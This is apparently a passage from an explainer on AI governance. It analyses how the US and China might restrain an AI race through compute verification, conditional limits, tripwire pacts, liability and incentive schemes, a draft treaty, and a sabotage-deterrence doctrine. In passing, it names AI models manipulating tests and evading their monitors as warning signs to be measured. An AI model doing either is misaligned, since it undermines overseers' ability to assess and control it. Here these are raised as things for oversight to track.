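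AI may also move too fast for this kind of diplomacy. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Rowland and Molina's paper, and Kyoto took effect more than seven years after its negotiations ended. Even the first missile limits, which involved only two governments, took two and a half years of talks, while a full-speed AI takeoff lasts 18 months in the scenario Gan uses.

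## Proposals for making restraint cheaper or safer for governments

Governments would find restraint easier to accept if it cost them less, or if they could count on their rivals to share the loss. In the earlier model of two rival states, a state whose rival holds back still gains by racing if

*S* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L*

where *S* is the strategic advantage it would win and the right-hand side is the expected harm from the danger it would add. The model leaves out what a government loses at home by holding back (call it *C*) and any penalty it can expect for racing (*F*). With both included, racing pays if

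*S* + *C* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L* + *F*

| Obstacle | Proposal | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being cheated | Checks on chips, data centres and training | *F* rises, because a rival that catches a cheat will race too |
| Fear of falling behind | Limits that bind only when others join | No state has to hold back alone |
| Fear of falling behind | A pact with agreed warning signs | *F* rises, and the two sides' estimates of *p*₁ move closer together |
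| Lost income and access | Certification tied to market access | *F* rises |
| Lost income and access | Sharing the benefits of AI | *S* falls |
| Company resistance | Liability, insurance, taxes, waivers and subsidies | *C* falls if caution becomes more profitable |
| All of these | A full treaty | *S* falls and *F* rises |
| All of these | A threat of sabotage | *F* rises |

### Checking what a rival is doing

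Suppose again that *S* is 60 and that racing alone adds danger worth 40. A state that secretly breaks an agreement expects 10, and one that keeps it expects −10. But if inspectors catch the violation early, the rival will start racing too, and both states will face the greater danger. If the cheating state's head start was worth only 20, it would then expect −80. Cheating is therefore worse than complying if the chance of getting caught in time is above 22%, so inspectors don't need to catch every violation.

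*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the job into confirming what known data centres do and making sure that no large hidden ones exist. A full system might work like this:

1. Each country declares its large data centres and what it uses the chips for.
2. Security features inside the chips log their activity, network taps intercept the data that passes between chips, and meters record how much power they draw.
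3. Inspectors repeat some of the declared work on chips that both sides trust, and check that all the declared work adds up to what the power readings imply.
4. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites, and whistleblowers can report them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking many kinds of agreement is probably feasible, even at short notice, but that most of the methods first need years of research and also require some cooperation from the countries under inspection. One of the hardest problems is telling what a chip is doing when its owner wants to hide it.

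Satellites can already find big data centres, and outside evaluators have begun working inside American companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests that evaluators can see much more than they can pass on. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. A company that hides such evidence from American rivals would be very unlikely to show it to Chinese inspectors.

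Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Voluntary evaluators can report a broken promise but can't punish it.

Companies and armed forces would lose secrecy under any strict inspection system, but there is at least some interest in verification in both the US and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

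### What better algorithms do to limits on computing power

Most verification plans count computing power, because chips are expensive and large numbers of them are hard to hide. In December 2026 Kaplan reported that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's and New York's laws set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, so they would miss them.

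Any fixed limit also becomes less effective over time. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to reach the same capability (an invented rate). A limit of 10^26 operations would then have to fall to about 10^25 within two years to keep capability where it was. The lower limit would be much harder to enforce. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. A run of 10^25 would need only 2,900 for the same period, and those would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

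backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fears that this undermines most plans for an international agreement. One of them, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster of chips big enough to use them. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

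Computing power still matters because researchers need it to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that research to make models more capable take up no more than 15% of a company's total computing power. This would limit research as a whole instead of single training runs. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The paper's example is a company that uses 64% of its computing power for this research. Under Tadepalli's formula, cutting that to 15% would slow progress to about 52% of its former speed,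 if nothing else changed.

Larsen and Dean estimate that if the cap began in January 2027, it would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster and would use it to arrange something stronger. Companies would lose much of their research, and auditors would have to tell research from customer service, which is harder than counting chips.

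A limit based on a model's pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI's chief scientist suggested, avoids counting chips but has its own flaws. Faisal cites figures from Kaplan's post in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. A limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss but scored only 137, while allowing the stronger o3. Companies could also game the limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high enough to look safe.

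Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade its monitors and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These figures relate more directly to governments' worries than a count of operations does, but only someone inside the company can check them.

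### Limits that bind only when others join

A government that fears falling behind could pass a limit that takes effect only when its rival adopts the same one. Inspectors would confirm that both sides were ready, the limits would begin on the same day, and either side could drop its limit if the other broke the agreement. The Montreal Protocol's delayed start worked similarly.

In the earlier example with *p*₁ at 8%, a state has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. With a conditional limit, it expects −10 if the rival joins and −100 if it doesn't, which is what it would get by racing anyway. It can therefore sign without any confidence that the rival will join. But both governments lose the freedom to speed up later.

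But as with the Baruch Plan, a government can make such an offer purely for show. Such suspicion already exists. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for AI developers and governments to slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before.

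Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, before negotiating with China, to gain time and show that it is serious. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. A pause would be more convincing than a conditional promise because it would use up part of the American lead, but that also makes the US government less likely to agree to it.

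### Amodei's range of agreements

Governments could also begin with agreements that hardly affect the race. According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei ranked four kinds of agreement from most to least feasible in the September essay.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Almost nothing | Finding secret military work |
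| Tests before release, possibly through a global standards body | Some delay, and some knowledge of how to find dangerous abilities | Models that a government uses but never releases |
| A speed limit on AI that improves itself | The fastest part of its progress | The work happens inside companies, out of sight |
| A full slowdown or pause | Most of the next generation of models | The reward for cheating is largest |

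A ban on AI-made biological weapons should be easy to sign because neither the US nor the Chinese government gains much from letting its companies' customers make these weapons. But a ban that requires governments to give up so little would also do little to prevent loss of control of AI.

The speed limit is the most interesting of the four because it would apply to the most dangerous part of the race. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. That holds if both sides slow down equally. If one cheats, *S* is at its highest, because a few months of unrestrained self-improvement could produce a very large lead.

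In November, Amodei (2026) turned to domestic law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing. It rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It also supports keeping export controls on China.

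Acting alone, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost absurdly small. If self-improvement took six more generations of Claude to run its course, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods would total 84 days. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is too short to allow this. Faisal reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which is a larger sacrifice than the waiting period but still a short delay.

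### A pact that does not need trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the United States and China agree on when to brake AI development without limiting its normal speed. Wagman assumes that the two governments will keep disagreeing about surveillance, censorship and military AI, but that neither wants to lose control of a system that can copy itself or help make a biological weapon.

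The governments in the pact would first choose warning signs. Wagman suggests a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards biological or cyber weapons, and unusual increases in the use of computing power. The pact would also specify which development steps must slow or stop when the signs appear. If the signs showed that danger was growing faster than the safeguards, those steps would stop before anyone reached the dangerous ability. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be easy enough to detect, and bad enough for the cheater, that keeping the pact makes sense.

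A penalty raises *F* in the condition for racing. Shared warning signs would also help two governments that assign different values to *p*₁, because they would have agreed beforehand on what counts as evidence.

A leading company would lose the most, since it would probably meet the warning signs first. Its government could easily join a treaty while those signs were far off, but it would have to comply when the lead was most valuable. It would then have a strong reason to argue that the signs were ambiguous, and its own companies would hold most of the evidence. Limits that took effect automatically might help, but a government that can build a superintelligence can probably ignore a treaty.

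### Market access and shared benefits

Sam Altman's plan would use access to American technology to enforce AI safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes it as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. A forum led by the United States would set the standards and certify the countries and companies that met them. It would use access to frontier models and markets to make others comply, so *F* would be the value of the access an uncertified country lost.

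A country without a frontier company has a small *S* and depends on foreign models, so it would probably join. China has less to lose by staying out, because it has its own models and the United States already restricts its chip supply. The forum would therefore put the most pressure on the countries whose restraint matters least. Other governments would also ask who would certify the United States.

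Benefit-sharing would reward countries for holding back. The leading countries could promise them cheap access to advanced models, a share of the revenue or help with medical research. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly offered help with civilian nuclear power to states that renounced nuclear weapons. In the earlier example, a country would no longer gain by racing against a restrained rival if the winner shared more than a third of its advantage.

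The leading country's companies and taxpayers would bear the cost. The larger problem is that nobody could force a country with superintelligence to keep its promise. Paying in instalments, starting before anyone wins, would help with the economic part but not the military part, because a government that shares its military lead no longer has one.

Middle powers could also enforce safety rules together. Suppose a rule costs a developer $10 billion a year and each of eight countries brings it $2 billion in profit (the numbers are invented). The developer would leave a single country that demanded compliance, but it would comply if six did, because leaving them all would cost it $12 billion. Some middle powers could also withhold exports, such as the Dutch machines that chipmakers need or South Korea's memory chips. But their own exporters would then lose sales, each member could attract investment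 by dropping out, and Washington could threaten tariffs or withdraw military support. A rule on sales also wouldn't affect a model that its developer uses only in-house.

### Making caution pay for companies

Liability rules have a limited effect because no company can pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It will therefore be far less careful than it should be. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that companies would pay for the risk of catastrophe while they still could.

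Governments could also require AI developers to carry insurance. Insurers would inspect developers and charge more for riskier work, so developers would pay every year for a distant danger. However, insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and the worst ones would bankrupt them too.

A risk tax would collect the money in advance. If the tax equaled the full expected damage, the developer in the example would owe $200 billion and would probably not build the model. But someone would have to decide whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%. The AI Futures Project sees the same weakness in rules based on assessed risk. If done well, these rules would reward companies for using safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, but a malicious or incompetent government could abuse such subjective judgements.

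An antitrust waiver removes a legal obstacle to companies agreeing on safety limits, and they might then ask for limits instead of fighting them. A narrow waiver would cover only safety limits, require companies to publish their agreements and expire after a few years. Companies could still use it to form a cartel that harms customers and smaller competitors, and their agreements would not bind a company that refused to take part.

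Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, prefers rewards because they are easier to pass in a deregulatory Washington. The proposals include:

- tax credits for safety research, modelled on those that encouraged drug companies to study rare diseases
- a tax credit of, say, 10% for customers who use certified AI
- priority in government contracts for companies that lead on safety
- a presidential medal for safety research.

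Arbel notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% to 2%, so even a modest credit might change how a company divides its resources. The customer credit would also affect foreign developers that wanted American buyers.

Taxpayers would pay for these rewards, and companies could relabel ordinary research as safety work. Arbel admits the two are hard to tell apart but thinks audits and the risk to a company's reputation would limit abuse. A more basic objection is that rewards add safety work without slowing anything else, which is why they are popular. Government contracts can also work against safety, as they did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

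A weak safety rule can be worse than no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Each decides how much to invest in safety, and they share the revenue. In a simplified version where they invest only in safety, revenue equals the final level of safety, each receives half, and each pays the square of the safety it adds.

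| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and final product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When a weak rule applies only to the final product, the developer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. The product ends up less safe than it would be with no rule. Strong requirements on both companies double the product's safety and raise both companies' profits, because each can invest without worrying that the other will take advantage. In the full model, which also includes performance, Laufer and colleagues find that rules on the developer alone never backfire.

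The model represents safety as a single number and leaves out foreign rivals. Still, it gives reason for concern about American state laws, which increasingly cover chatbots and automated decisions but require little of the companies that train the underlying models.

### A full treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty to address all these obstacles. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI advances but keep today's safe applications. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold, and requires monitoring of runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep their chips at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a banned run.

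Under this treaty, governments would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. It would therefore address Kaplan's finding better than a limit on computing power alone, which would weaken with each new technique. If the treaty worked, neither side could win the prize, and *S* would be close to zero.

Frontier companies would have to give up their next models, and researchers would lose the freedom to study and publish some ideas. Policing research is the hardest part of the treaty to defend. Inspectors can seal a data centre, but a government would need very intrusive powers to find every notebook that might contain a banned algorithm. Cheating would also become more tempting as the treaty succeeded, because a secret project would have fewer competitors.

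### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of restraint that needs no agreement. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the others with AI. A power responding this way would start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

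Successful sabotage takes away the racer's prize, but it also removes the danger the racer had added. The threat therefore deters mainly through the equipment it would destroy. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q* and destroys equipment worth *K*, racing pays only if

(1 − *q*) × [*S* − (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L*] > *qK*

If *S* is 60 and the added danger is 40, a 50% chance of sabotage deters a state that would lose more than 20 if sabotaged. At an 80% chance, a loss of more than 5 is enough.

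This plan is attractive because neither side has to trust the other or admit inspectors. But each has to know how close its rival is, because a strike that comes too late achieves nothing, and bombing a data centre that served only hospitals and banks may start a war between nuclear powers. Better algorithms also weaken the threat, because they let a project fit in an ordinary building, which makes it hard to find and easy to rebuild.
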